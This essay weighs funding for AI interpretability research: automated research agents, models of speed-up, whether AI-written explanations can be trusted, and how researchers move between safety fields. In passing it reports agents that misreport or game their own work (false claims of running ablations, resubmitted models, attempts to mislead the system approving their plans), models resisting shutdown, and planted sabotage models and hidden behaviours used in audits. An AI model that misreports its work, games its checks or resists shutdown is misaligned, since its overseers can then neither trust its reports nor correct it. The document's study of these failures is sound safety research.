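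Newer agents are better, though they still trail experts. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and asked them to find the best match for each among the 131,072 features of an SAE. The top overall score was 66, compared with 86 for features experts chose. The best agent nearly matched the experts at finding features that activate only on the right texts (93 against 99), but was much worse at finding features that steer the model towards the concept (31 against 58). The agents could design good experiments but often misread the results.

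### Why a funder might wait

The agents are already cheap per feature, with Parkhamchuk and Payne's costing between $0.39 and $1.70, but labelling all 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost between $12 million and $51 million, and the labels would be no better than Delphi's. A funder who waits for an agent that is twice as good at a tenth of the price loses little, unless somebody needs the labels before then.

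She may not have to pay for the improvement either. In Tan and colleagues' test, the agents' ranking closely followed the same models' ranking on a general index of capability. AI companies are spending enormous sums to raise general capability, and interpretability would benefit even if no philanthropist funded agents. Tools built around the weaknesses of today's models could also become useless. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a way to save its observations because it forgot them during long investigations, and a later model might not need this.

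### What people would have to build first

Better models may still lack what they need to do interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks the field should invest now in learning how to keep up, in case AI capabilities research becomes much faster. The team also calls today's agents "the worst they will ever be", but that supports waiting equally well, so its argument depends on the point about keeping up. If capabilities research speeds up suddenly, a field that has never used agents would have to learn how to use them while the models it studies change every few weeks.

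The team wants agents that can find out what caused an action that a monitor has flagged. The agents would be too expensive to run on every action, but cheaper than a human investigation.

Three kinds of preparation seem likely to last. The first is tools that agents can use. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, based on several months of using agents for interpretability research, describes a general-purpose notebook where the agent can run experiments as the most important tool. The company released a basic version of the notebook and a set of interpretability tasks.

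Agents also need test models with known answers, like the 56 in *AuditBench*, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an agent's findings are correct or just persuasive. In 2026, Anthropic tested its own audits this way. It trained three models to sabotage work inside the company, mixed them with two harmless ones, and asked a human auditor and an auditing agent to work out together which were which.

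People who can check the agents' findings take the longest to train. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by intervening on the model. But he thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Funders can't hire experienced reviewers at short notice, and reviewers usually gain that experience by doing the research themselves.

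Published research is another input. Anthropic's automated researchers, discussed below, achieved about 30 per cent less on one problem when they worked without a survey of earlier work. This comes from a single run in each condition, but it suggests that human research done today could make later agents more productive.

### A model of the choice

How much preparation is worth depends on how much of the work it would let agents do. Suppose agents can do a fraction f of interpretability research ten times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year then takes (1 − f) + f/10 years, so the total speed-up is

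1 / ((1 − f) + f/10).

If agents can do half of the field's work, and do it ten times as fast as people, the speed-up is only 1.8 times, because people still need half a year to do their half of a year's work. If agents can do 80% of the work, the speed-up is 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the field's output if they were limited to half the work, so widening the range of tasks agents can do matters more than making them faster at the ones they already do.

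Suppose a funder has a budget of 100, and each unit buys one unit of research at today's speed. She can spend everything once the agents arrive, or spend 20 now on research that also prepares for them and 80 later. These numbers are illustrative.

| Plan | Value of f when agents arrive | Speed-up | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 100 later | 0.50 | 1.8 | 182 |
| Spend 20 now and 80 later | 0.80 | 3.6 | 306 |
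| Spend 20 now and 80 later | 0.52 | 1.9 | 170 |

Spending now is much better than waiting if it raises f to 0.8, and worse if it raises f only to 0.52. The two plans are equal at about 0.56, so spending now doesn't have to raise f by much to be the better plan. This assumes that the first 20 units also produce 20 units of ordinary research. If all the money goes into tools that yield no findings, f has to reach 0.62 for the plans to be equal.

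The model leaves out a reason to wait and a reason to spend now. If somebody else would raise f to 0.8 anyway, a funder who waits gets 357 units, more than under any plan in the table. Companies will probably pay for better coding agents, so she should avoid paying for those, but they have less reason to build public collections of models with hidden flaws. However, the money she saves is worthless if powerful AI arrives before she can spend it. If the chance of that is above 36 per cent, spending now is better even when preparation raises f only to 0.52.

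### What the 2026 evidence says

Nobody has measured f for interpretability. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before gives a rough comparison. If agents working ten times as fast as people on part of the research caused all of that acceleration, f would be 0.56. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times would put f between 0.26 and 0.74. But the estimate is for capabilities research, where researchers can quickly test ideas on benchmarks.

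Some alignment research can be scored in the same way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

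Twenty-eight safety researchers, averaging two and a half years' experience, proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $128 for that time, less than the $150 that one researcher received for an hour. The $128 excludes the computing for training. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The comparison is unfair to the people because they could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

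In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72. The result is striking, but the audit covers only the same ten problems, and two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

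Agents did much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one question each. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

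The agents had suggested directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and reported the weak results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them.

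Companies' own claims are harder to assess. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The claim, if true, would fit the other results, since post-training usually has a score to improve. OpenAI's internal data show that the length of real tasks AI can finish is growing slowly, which fits the failures on open-ended work.

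Some interpretability tasks have a right answer, such as finding a planted behaviour or predicting what will happen when someone changes an activation, but deciding which mechanism in a new model is worth studying, or whether an explanation leaves out something important, does not. The feature-labelling agents show the danger of judging such work by a poor score. Money spent now is therefore most likely to raise f if it funds better ways to score the work, and least likely to if it pays people to do by hand what agents can nearly do already.

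### Whether other safety work gains more

If agents make every kind of safety research three times as productive, no field has a new claim on the others' money. With logarithmic returns, even a gain for interpretability alone changes nothing. Suppose agents multiply the field's output by s, so that x units of money do the work of s·x. The good done is then

w log(s·x) = w log x + w log s.

The second term is a bonus that doesn't depend on x, so the next dollar does as much good as it did before.

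With square-root returns, which may suit young fields better, a field's share is proportional to s times the square of its weight. In the earlier example, this gave interpretability 15 per cent. That share would rise to 27 per cent if agents doubled output only in interpretability, and fall to 11 per cent if they doubled it only in evaluations.

So far, evaluations seem to have gained at least as much from automation as interpretability has. They also need only a model and some computing power, and they are easier for agents. Anthropic's test-writing agent did well in 88 per cent of runs, while its investigator agent found the hidden goal in 42 per cent, although these were different tasks. Anthropic's tool Petri already automates much of building a behavioural test, running it and reading the transcripts. In *AuditBench*, the tools that helped agents most were also behavioural.

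Automated researchers also increase the demand for evaluations, because they can fix only what somebody can measure. Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures, for which no benchmark exists, as the first weakness of their approach. This demand could also help interpretability, because evaluators can use its findings to decide what to test for. In *AuditBench*, for example, the agent found one model's hidden views on regulation after an SAE showed unusually strong features for AI governance.

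Scalable oversight probably gains less from agents directly, since it deals with tasks whose results are hard to judge. But someone has to supervise thousands of automated experiments, so its share of the portfolio should rise as agents do more of the research. Automation is therefore a weak reason to give interpretability a larger share now, although it changes how the field should use the share it has.

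### Trusting explanations that an AI wrote

Agents can write convincing reports that are false. Tan found agents claiming to have removed parts of a model to test a hypothesis when their code had not done so. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and it might miss some cheating by agents that run on the same model.

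Honest mistakes may be the bigger problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a model safe. Such errors are most likely on tasks that people find hard to judge, which include much of the interpretability research that agents have not yet mastered.

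Natural-language autoencoders show how hard it can be to notice such errors. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation points in nearly the same direction as the original. The description must therefore contain enough information to identify the activation, but *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that nothing in the training forces the description to be true.

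*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared the scores of true and false descriptions of a model's activations, using 40 conversations. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An auditor who relied on this kind of score could easily accept a description that correctly identified the conversation but was wrong about the model's intentions.

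The method can be improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended it to use activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims it made. They judged it by practical tasks, such as catching a model that has silently made something up. Performance rose on every task early in training, but on some it could fall again with long training. Without those tasks, researchers might have trained for too long and made the tool worse.

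Another safeguard is to rerun the work instead of reading about it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an agent from Tan's group that checks whether interpretability code does what its write-up says, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether they hold in new settings. In 30 pieces of research by people and agents, it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the agent itself, but people can at least test it on research in which they have planted errors.

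Checking time also lowers the speed-up. If checking agents' results takes people a fifth of the time the tasks used to take, the speed-up falls from 1.8 to 1.5 when f is 0.5, and from 3.6 to 2.3 when f is 0.8. Reliable automatic checks are therefore worth more as agents take over more of the work. A funder could reasonably leave most feature labelling and routine circuit analysis for later, and pay now for planted-error tests, code that others can rerun, and enough experienced researchers to recognise a wrong explanation.

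## Comparative advantage: who should do interpretability

A field's progress depends on who works in it as well as how many people do. An outstanding interpretability researcher may still do more good in evaluations, and interpretability may be the best field for someone who is mediocre at it.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

Someone has an absolute advantage in a kind of work if they would produce more of it than another person, and a comparative advantage if they would give up less other work for each unit they produce. Suppose researcher A could produce 6 units of research a year in either interpretability or evaluations, and researcher B could produce 3 in interpretability but only 1 in evaluations. A has the absolute advantage in both, but B has the comparative advantage in interpretability, because B gives up only a third of a unit of evaluations for each unit of interpretability,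 while A gives up one.

If all units are equally valuable and each field needs one researcher, A should do evaluations and B interpretability, for a total of 9 units. Swapping them gives 7, even though A is the better interpretability researcher.

If either field can be left empty, A and B could also produce 9 units by both doing interpretability. So the example shows where B should work, but where A should work depends on how much each field's next unit is worth. A should do interpretability only if its next unit is worth more than the next unit of evaluations. B should do it as long as its next unit is worth more than a third of the next unit of evaluations. If interpretability gradually loses value, A should therefore leave it before B does, even though A is the better researcher.

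### Companies, universities, nonprofits and governments

The companies that build the leading models can study them before release, and they have the training data and the computing power. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The team found some signs that the model recognised tests, and outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading". Outsiders rarely see such records. Companies also lack this access to their rivals' models. When Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even under the clearest instructions, the Google DeepMind team could only guess why.

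Access also makes open-ended exploration more rewarding. Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic is often among the first to look inside a new model, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting wherever it starts. The Google DeepMind team advises most researchers to reassess after about two weeks, but thinks Lindsey's team can safely explore for longer. Companies may therefore have an absolute advantage even in curiosity-driven science. But when their researchers do this science, they give up time they could spend auditing unreleased models, which almost nobody else can do. University researchers give up much less, so they have the comparative advantage in science that doesn't require the newest model.

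David Bau, who runs a university interpretability group, defended that kind of science in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to the Google DeepMind team. He divides his lab's work into catching models that hide what they know, helping people understand more in a world full of AI, and asking basic questions such as what thinking is. He considers helping people understand more the most important of the three, and thinks the field does too little of it. This work includes teaching people things that AI systems have learned but no human knew. A company that sells AI to do people's work for them may have little reason to fund it, which makes it a good subject for a university.

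Bau, like Ngo, points to Galileo, who turned his spyglass from distant ships to the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. One reader objected that Galileo wasn't exploring idly, since he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Academic freedom helps researchers most when they already have a major scientific question to work on.

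Universities don't always use this freedom well. Amodei complains that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance" in academia. He says he heard that a major conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject for reasons that looked like pretexts, though he isn't sure the report is true.

Nonprofits and governments can offer independence. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller asks what happens when the companies that explain AI models also own them and sell access to them. She points to an Anthropic post with a "Try Claude" button at the top, above a discussion of concepts of emotion inside Claude.

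An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows how much independence can matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI used tests it had chosen in advance, including some that were not public, and found the model about eight months behind. The evaluation measured capabilities, but a company that explains its own model's internals has the same incentive to present the model favourably. CAISI could run the model itself because DeepSeek had released the weights. To examine the internals of a closed model, it would need the developer's cooperation.

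Some nonprofits also produce things that companies have little reason to give away. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, explains in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that it publishes the training data, code and weights for its fully open models. Most open models come without their training data. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, relays the view that this rules out whole lines of research, such as studying how the data shape a model's cultural assumptions.

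### Whether outsiders can keep up

Amodei's case for universities rests partly on his claim that much interpretability research needs little computing power, and published research partly supports him. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 (a few counted twice) that needed access to a model's weights. About 27 per cent examined the model's internals. University researchers helped write 87 per cent of the whole sample, although this probably overstates their role because companies publish less of what they do. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights, small enough to run on one specialised chip or a small cluster.

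But the researchers depended on companies to release those models. In 137 papers that used closed models, almost all the work consisted of writing prompts and studying the answers. OpenAI's interface let outsiders train a model further on their own data and see a few statistics about the process, but not the model's internals. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own.

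Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. Its earlier figure was three months.
- For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

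A rise from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is growing, especially since the averages cover different periods. The gap could still grow. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A delay of four to eight months does little harm to research on how networks represent concepts. The core claims of Anthropic's global workspace paper, for instance, also held on an open model. The delay matters more when a worrying behaviour first appears in a closed model, because outsiders then have to wait for an open model that shows it too, or train one to imitate the behaviour.

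Cost may be a bigger obstacle. The largest open models are now far larger than those in Miller and colleagues' sample. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI. That is 40 times as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so just storing them in memory would require 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Tiny models are still cheap, but Google DeepMind's team warns that their quirks may not carry over to the leading ones. A university group with a modest budget will therefore do best with mid-sized open models. Amodei's claim holds for the science and methods such a group can develop on those, but not for auditing the newest models, which outsiders lack the access to do however much computing power they have.

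### What interpretability researchers are good at

Individuals have comparative advantages too. Google DeepMind's team lists what it considers its own, and expects many other interpretability researchers to share them.

One comparative advantage is skill in working with model internals. In a project the team supervised, every example in a model's training data contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They found directions in the model's activations that represented the unwanted concepts and removed them during training. Most machine-learning researchers would have tried to improve the data.

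Another is discovering things without knowing in advance what to look for. Researchers using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up stumbled on features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer it would normally decline to give, or claim not to know the answer to a simple question.

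The team also claims an advantage in qualitative explanation, which means finding the main factors behind a particular behaviour, as it did for shutdown resistance. This depends on a scientific habit of considering several explanations and trying to disprove each. The team admits that the habit is "hardly unique to interpretability" and that its scarcity is hard to judge. It thinks the habit is more common among interpretability researchers than among people who build frontier models, but sees a smaller difference between interpretability researchers and academic machine learning researchers.

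Google DeepMind's team says in its companion essay that interpretability is weak at giving complete or precise explanations. The team sees only a limited advantage for interpretability in AI control, except in building monitors that take little compute, such as probes, and in investigating suspicious actions that a monitor has flagged.

The team concludes that interpretability researchers should often do work that isn't interpretability. Its main example is a project that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests. The team doesn't count this as mechanistic interpretability, because the aim was to change the model's behaviour rather than explain it, but thinks interpretability researchers were the best people to do it. It also advises researchers to check whether a project uses their strengths and to consider doing something else if it doesn't.

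### Whether the field shrinks or changes its name

The team sorts research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it tries to explain the model:

| | Tries to explain the model | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing circuits | Steering, or probes that detect misuse |
| Does not use internals | Reading the chain of thought to find out why a model acted | Most ordinary machine learning |

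It used to work only in the top left cell. It now accepts any work that uses a model's internals or tries to explain the model, which covers every cell except the bottom right.

This change could greatly affect interpretability's measured share of alignment research. Suppose alignment has 500 researchers, including 100 on interpretability teams who all do mechanistic interpretability and 30 elsewhere who explain models without using their internals. Suppose the teams then follow Google DeepMind's advice, and 50 of their members still do mechanistic interpretability, 25 use internals for other purposes, 15 explain models without internals, and 10 do ordinary machine learning.

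| How interpretability is counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on an interpretability team | 20% | 20% |
| Mechanistic interpretability only | 20% | 10% |
| Any use of internals or attempt to explain a model | 26% | 24% |

Research that uses models' internals to explain how they work has halved, although no team has lost anyone, so McAleese's headcount by organisation would not change. A funder who wants to support this research should therefore ask what a team is trying to find out in its projects, since she can learn little from its name.

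The wider definition also affects how much credit the field deserves. If steering Sonnet 4.5 was not interpretability, one of the field's best practical successes is evidence for employing people with these skills. That success supports funding more interpretability research only if people learn the skills by doing the research, or if the research produces the tools they use. Both are plausible, but the steering itself needed only simple tools.

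### Why advantages are hard to judge

People can learn new skills, so a comparative advantage may not last. Suppose researcher B produces 3 units a year in interpretability, but after switching to evaluations would produce 1 unit in the first year while learning and then 4 units a year. Over five years, B would produce 17 units by switching, compared with 15 by staying. Over two years, B would produce 5 instead of 6. The two choices are equal at three years, so retraining makes sense only if B expects the work to matter for longer than that. A researcher with very short timelines should mostly use the skills she already has.

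Another problem is that the Google DeepMind team listed its own strengths, and nobody has tested that list by giving the same problems to interpretability researchers and to equally experienced people from other fields. The team also notices a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, towards sophisticated and intellectually satisfying methods. A researcher with that bias will tend to overestimate how many problems need her skills. Trying the simplest methods first, as the team recommends, is a partial check, because if a prompt solves a problem, her skills probably gave her no advantage on it.

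People also work harder on what they enjoy. If researcher A finds evaluations dull and produces only 4 units a year there instead of 6, A should stay in interpretability unless a unit of evaluations is worth more than 1.5 times as much as a unit of interpretability. The Google DeepMind team thinks many researchers can avoid this choice by finding practical projects that satisfy their curiosity, such as working out why a model deceived someone.

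Richard Ngo has the same worry about choosing research by comparative advantage as about ten-year deadlines. Comparative advantage is easier to judge when people can estimate what each choice would produce. A and B could compare their likely output in feature labelling or test-writing fairly well, but neither could say how many units a new theory of how networks represent concepts would be worth, or which of them was more likely to find it.

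## Competition for researchers between interpretability and other safety work

An extra interpretability researcher takes nothing away from other safety work if she would otherwise have written commercial software. If she would otherwise have worked on evaluations, that work loses what she would have achieved there. A large interpretability share therefore sets back other safety work much less if interpretability mostly recruits people who would otherwise have worked outside safety.

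### Recruitment and displacement

Suppose 500 people do technical safety research, 100 of them in interpretability, and interpretability then gains 50. If all 50 come from outside safety, interpretability's share rises from 20 to 27 per cent and the other fields keep their 400 people. If all 50 come from other safety work, the share rises only slightly more, to 30 per cent, but the other fields lose an eighth of their staff.

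Suppose a newcomer does 2 units of good a year in interpretability and would do 3 in evaluations. If a proportion p of newcomers would otherwise have worked on evaluations, and the rest outside safety, recruiting one to interpretability adds 2 − 3p units a year on average. This recruiting does good overall as long as p is below two-thirds, even though each newcomer would do more good in evaluations.

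The best evidence about p comes from the mentoring programme MATS (formerly SERI MATS). *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Kidd and Vaughan, 2024) reports what the programme's 63 scholars said they would have done that winter without it. Of these, 24 per cent would have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent would have done it with one. Another 21 per cent would have worked at technology companies outside alignment, and 13 per cent would have taken classes. So roughly 37 per cent would have done alignment research anyway. Even if all of them would have chosen evaluations, each newcomer in the example above would still add 0.9 units.

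The survey covered scholars in every subject, not just interpretability, and asked about a single winter. Someone who would have spent that winter taking classes might have joined an evaluations team a year later.

The formula also leaves out the choice programmes and funders make about which places to fund. If an outsider would accept a place in either interpretability or evaluations, and there is money for only one, giving her the interpretability place loses a unit of good, even though nobody has left evaluations. The loss from giving interpretability a large share therefore depends both on what its newcomers would otherwise do and on whether it uses money or supervision that other fields could have used.

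### Why newcomers choose interpretability

Beginners can do real interpretability research with few resources. Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that his team's study of shutdown resistance could have been done outside a company like Google DeepMind, because anyone could do such work on a good open model. When he chose scholars for the winter 2023–24 programme, he asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. A student can find out in a weekend whether she likes the subject.

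Interpretability training draws in more people than the field has places for. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes a five-week online programme for about 32 candidates, of whom about eight go on to 12 weeks of in-person research. The other 24 or so have spent more than a month learning interpretability. Drew and colleagues quote one earlier trainee who missed the final selection but left eager to do more and kept following the field closely.

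Newcomers also need papers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60 per cent of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in safety. Interpretability work is more likely than evaluations work to lead to a publishable paper.

Well-known mentors also attract researchers to interpretability, and Nanda is one of the best known. But according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although it still needs people.

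These attractions probably work on different people. Cheap experiments and online teaching let outsiders who might never have started otherwise try safety research. Papers and famous mentors also appeal to people who have already decided to work on safety and would otherwise have gone into another part of it.

### The argument over ARENA's students

Segerie's strongest figure for crowding was interpretability's share of the final projects at ARENA in June 2023. An organiser replied in the comments under his essay that these projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that the course had not at first tried to steer students towards safety topics. Students drifted towards interpretability because they spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it, and because it let them both get a feel for safety research and learn engineering. Another reader thought junior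 researchers had few other productive options.

The organiser's one piece of evidence on recruitment was students' answers about how their views on AI safety had changed. Some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and some less, but they had moved much more uniformly in favour of technical safety research as a whole. This suggests that interpretability served as practice material for a course that recruited people to every field of technical safety. The organiser, however, later joined Nanda's interpretability group at MATS.

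If junior researchers have few other options, drawing them into interpretability takes little away from other safety work. But a training programme can give them more options by writing beginners' projects in evaluations or control, which teach the same engineering. Neither reply to Segerie shows where ARENA's students went to work afterwards.

The mix was different that summer at MATS, where scholars do research with a mentor. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

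### What the training programmes offered

Interpretability's share of MATS then jumped. In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of scholars' talks were about interpretability, and 37 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability specifically. The organisers decided this was too much. MATS had about 60 scholars, and they estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so they worried that the programme could unintentionally steer the whole field. They planned to take fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability and more in evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

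The later figures come from three sources. MATS (2025) lists the posters that its 98 scholars presented in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd of MATS gives the programme's mix as of January 2026 in an interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of applications, sorts the mentors' groups for summer 2026 by subject.

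| Programme | What was counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, June 2023 | 16 final projects | 88% | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20% (mechanistic only) | About 33% (with demonstrations) | – |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Talks | 52% | – | – |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 63 posters, leaving out security | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| MATS, January 2026 | Whole programme | 26% | 27% | 18% |
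| MATS, summer 2026 | 34 groups doing empirical work | 24% | 32% | 38% |

The summer 2026 row leaves out Nanda's group, which selects its own scholars, and counts one group under both interpretability and control.

These shares reflect how MATS selects people more than what newcomers want. MATS chooses its mentors first and then finds scholars to suit them, so the mix can change a lot from one cohort to the next. The categories are also loose. A summer 2025 project that used probes and steering to study a model's concept of itself is listed under evaluations, while one listed under interpretability used simple AI-driven tools to look for biases in reward models. SPAR (2025), a part-time alternative in which mentors supervise three-month projects, lets one project carry several labels. In the spring 2026 list on its website, SPAR tags a plan to detect deception from a model's internals as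 alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

Despite these flaws, the table suggests that interpretability no longer dominates researcher training. Since 2025 it has made up between a sixth and a quarter of MATS, close to its share of the technical field.

### Whether the same people apply

Applications show competition for researchers better than the number of places does. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026. After two rounds of screening, 804 people could choose which mentors to apply to. Of these, 604 applied to at least one interpretability group and 699 to at least one group evaluating dangerous capabilities.

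Those two numbers add up to 1,303, which is 499 more than the number of people, so at least 499 people must have applied to both. That is 83 per cent of interpretability applicants, most of whom were evidently willing to consider evaluations. But applying to an extra group takes much less commitment than accepting a place in it, and the count excludes people who applied only to Nanda, who may be the most attached to interpretability.

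Interpretability was also only slightly harder to get into. Mentors listed 6.8 per cent of interpretability applicants as people they wanted, compared with 8.6 per cent for evaluations and 9.4 per cent for control and oversight.

MATS mentors in different research areas favoured somewhat different skills. MATS scored applicants on research skills, machine-learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills, then estimated how each score affected the chance of selection. A mathematics score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of selection by about 3.2 in interpretability, but had close to no effect in evaluations, where it multiplied them by 0.9. Control and oversight mentors favoured software engineering and soft skills.

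An applicant with outstanding mathematics and ordinary engineering may therefore get an interpretability place and no other offer, in which case she displaces nobody. But the estimate for interpretability rests on 325 applicants with complete scores, and mentors had selected only 41 people from the pool of 604. The estimate also describes what mentors look for, which may differ from what the work requires. According to MATS's (2026) overview of the same analysis, all the application data together explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their scholars in three earlier cohorts.

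### Competition for places and supervisors

In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. It gave each place to the mentor whose next scholar seemed most valuable, so each place given to interpretability left one fewer for other work, such as evaluations. The organisers thought that even the applicants who just missed out were generally quite talented. More money would have let MATS train some of them, adding researchers in every subject. When MATS lowered the scholars' stipend from $40 an hour to $30, the saving paid for about 18 more scholars.

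By late 2025, supervision was the scarcest resource in much of the field. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year and found that technical organisations had plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to guide them, even where they had the money to hire. In 2023–24, 95 per cent of mentors had already reported that supervising another scholar would take time from their own research.

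When supervisors are scarce, how much interpretability displaces other safety work depends on which subjects they can supervise. A mentor who can supervise only interpretability takes few researchers from other fields, because closing her group would create no places in evaluations. If she could supervise either, her choice determines what everyone under her works on. When a senior researcher with four juniors switches from evaluations to interpretability, evaluations loses five researchers.

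Some mentors can supervise both interpretability and other safety work. In summer 2025, Joe Benton supervised MATS projects listed under interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control. MATS describes a group of Anthropic mentors who offer projects on control, scalable oversight, model internals and several other subjects, and who match scholars to projects after admission. In a group like that, an extra interpretability project probably takes the place of another safety project.

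Surveys of employers mostly describe the kind of person they want, rather than the subject:

- *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 interviews, found that the large AI companies wanted experienced "iterators", people who are good at running experiments, to clear a backlog.
- Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that employers struggled to find chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The job board of 80,000 Hours, which ran the survey, then listed more than 300 safety roles.
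- BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* names people who can lead a piece of work on their own.

If employers in every field want people who can work independently, a researcher who learns to do so in interpretability becomes useful to all of them. Competition would then be strongest for senior researchers, and counting students' projects would not show it.

### People and groups that have changed fields

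Individual careers suggest that the skills transfer in both directions. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in summer 2025 began with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, and he says they did fantastically. He had picked them from a very large number of applicants, so the success of these unusually able newcomers doesn't show how quickly an average evaluator could retrain.

Joseph Bloom moved from interpretability to a government testing body. He trained in Nanda's group and now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, where he works on loss of control and model monitoring as well as interpretability, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. His team has published research on detecting sandbagging, which is a problem for evaluators. A count of people leaving evaluations for interpretability would overstate the loss to evaluations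 if it ignored people like him.

*Arthur Conmy*, a MATS mentor profile, describes a career across several kinds of safety work. Conmy worked at Redwood Research and Google DeepMind and is now at Anthropic, and his subjects include interpretability, AI control and alignment training. At Google DeepMind he ran a new applied interpretability team. In 2025 the company advertised for a colleague to join him, asking for machine-learning engineering experience and some hands-on interpretability work. One of the likely tasks was to build probes against cyberattacks for the Frontier Safety team, which also tests models for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who left an evaluations group for that job would still have been helping with some of the same problems.

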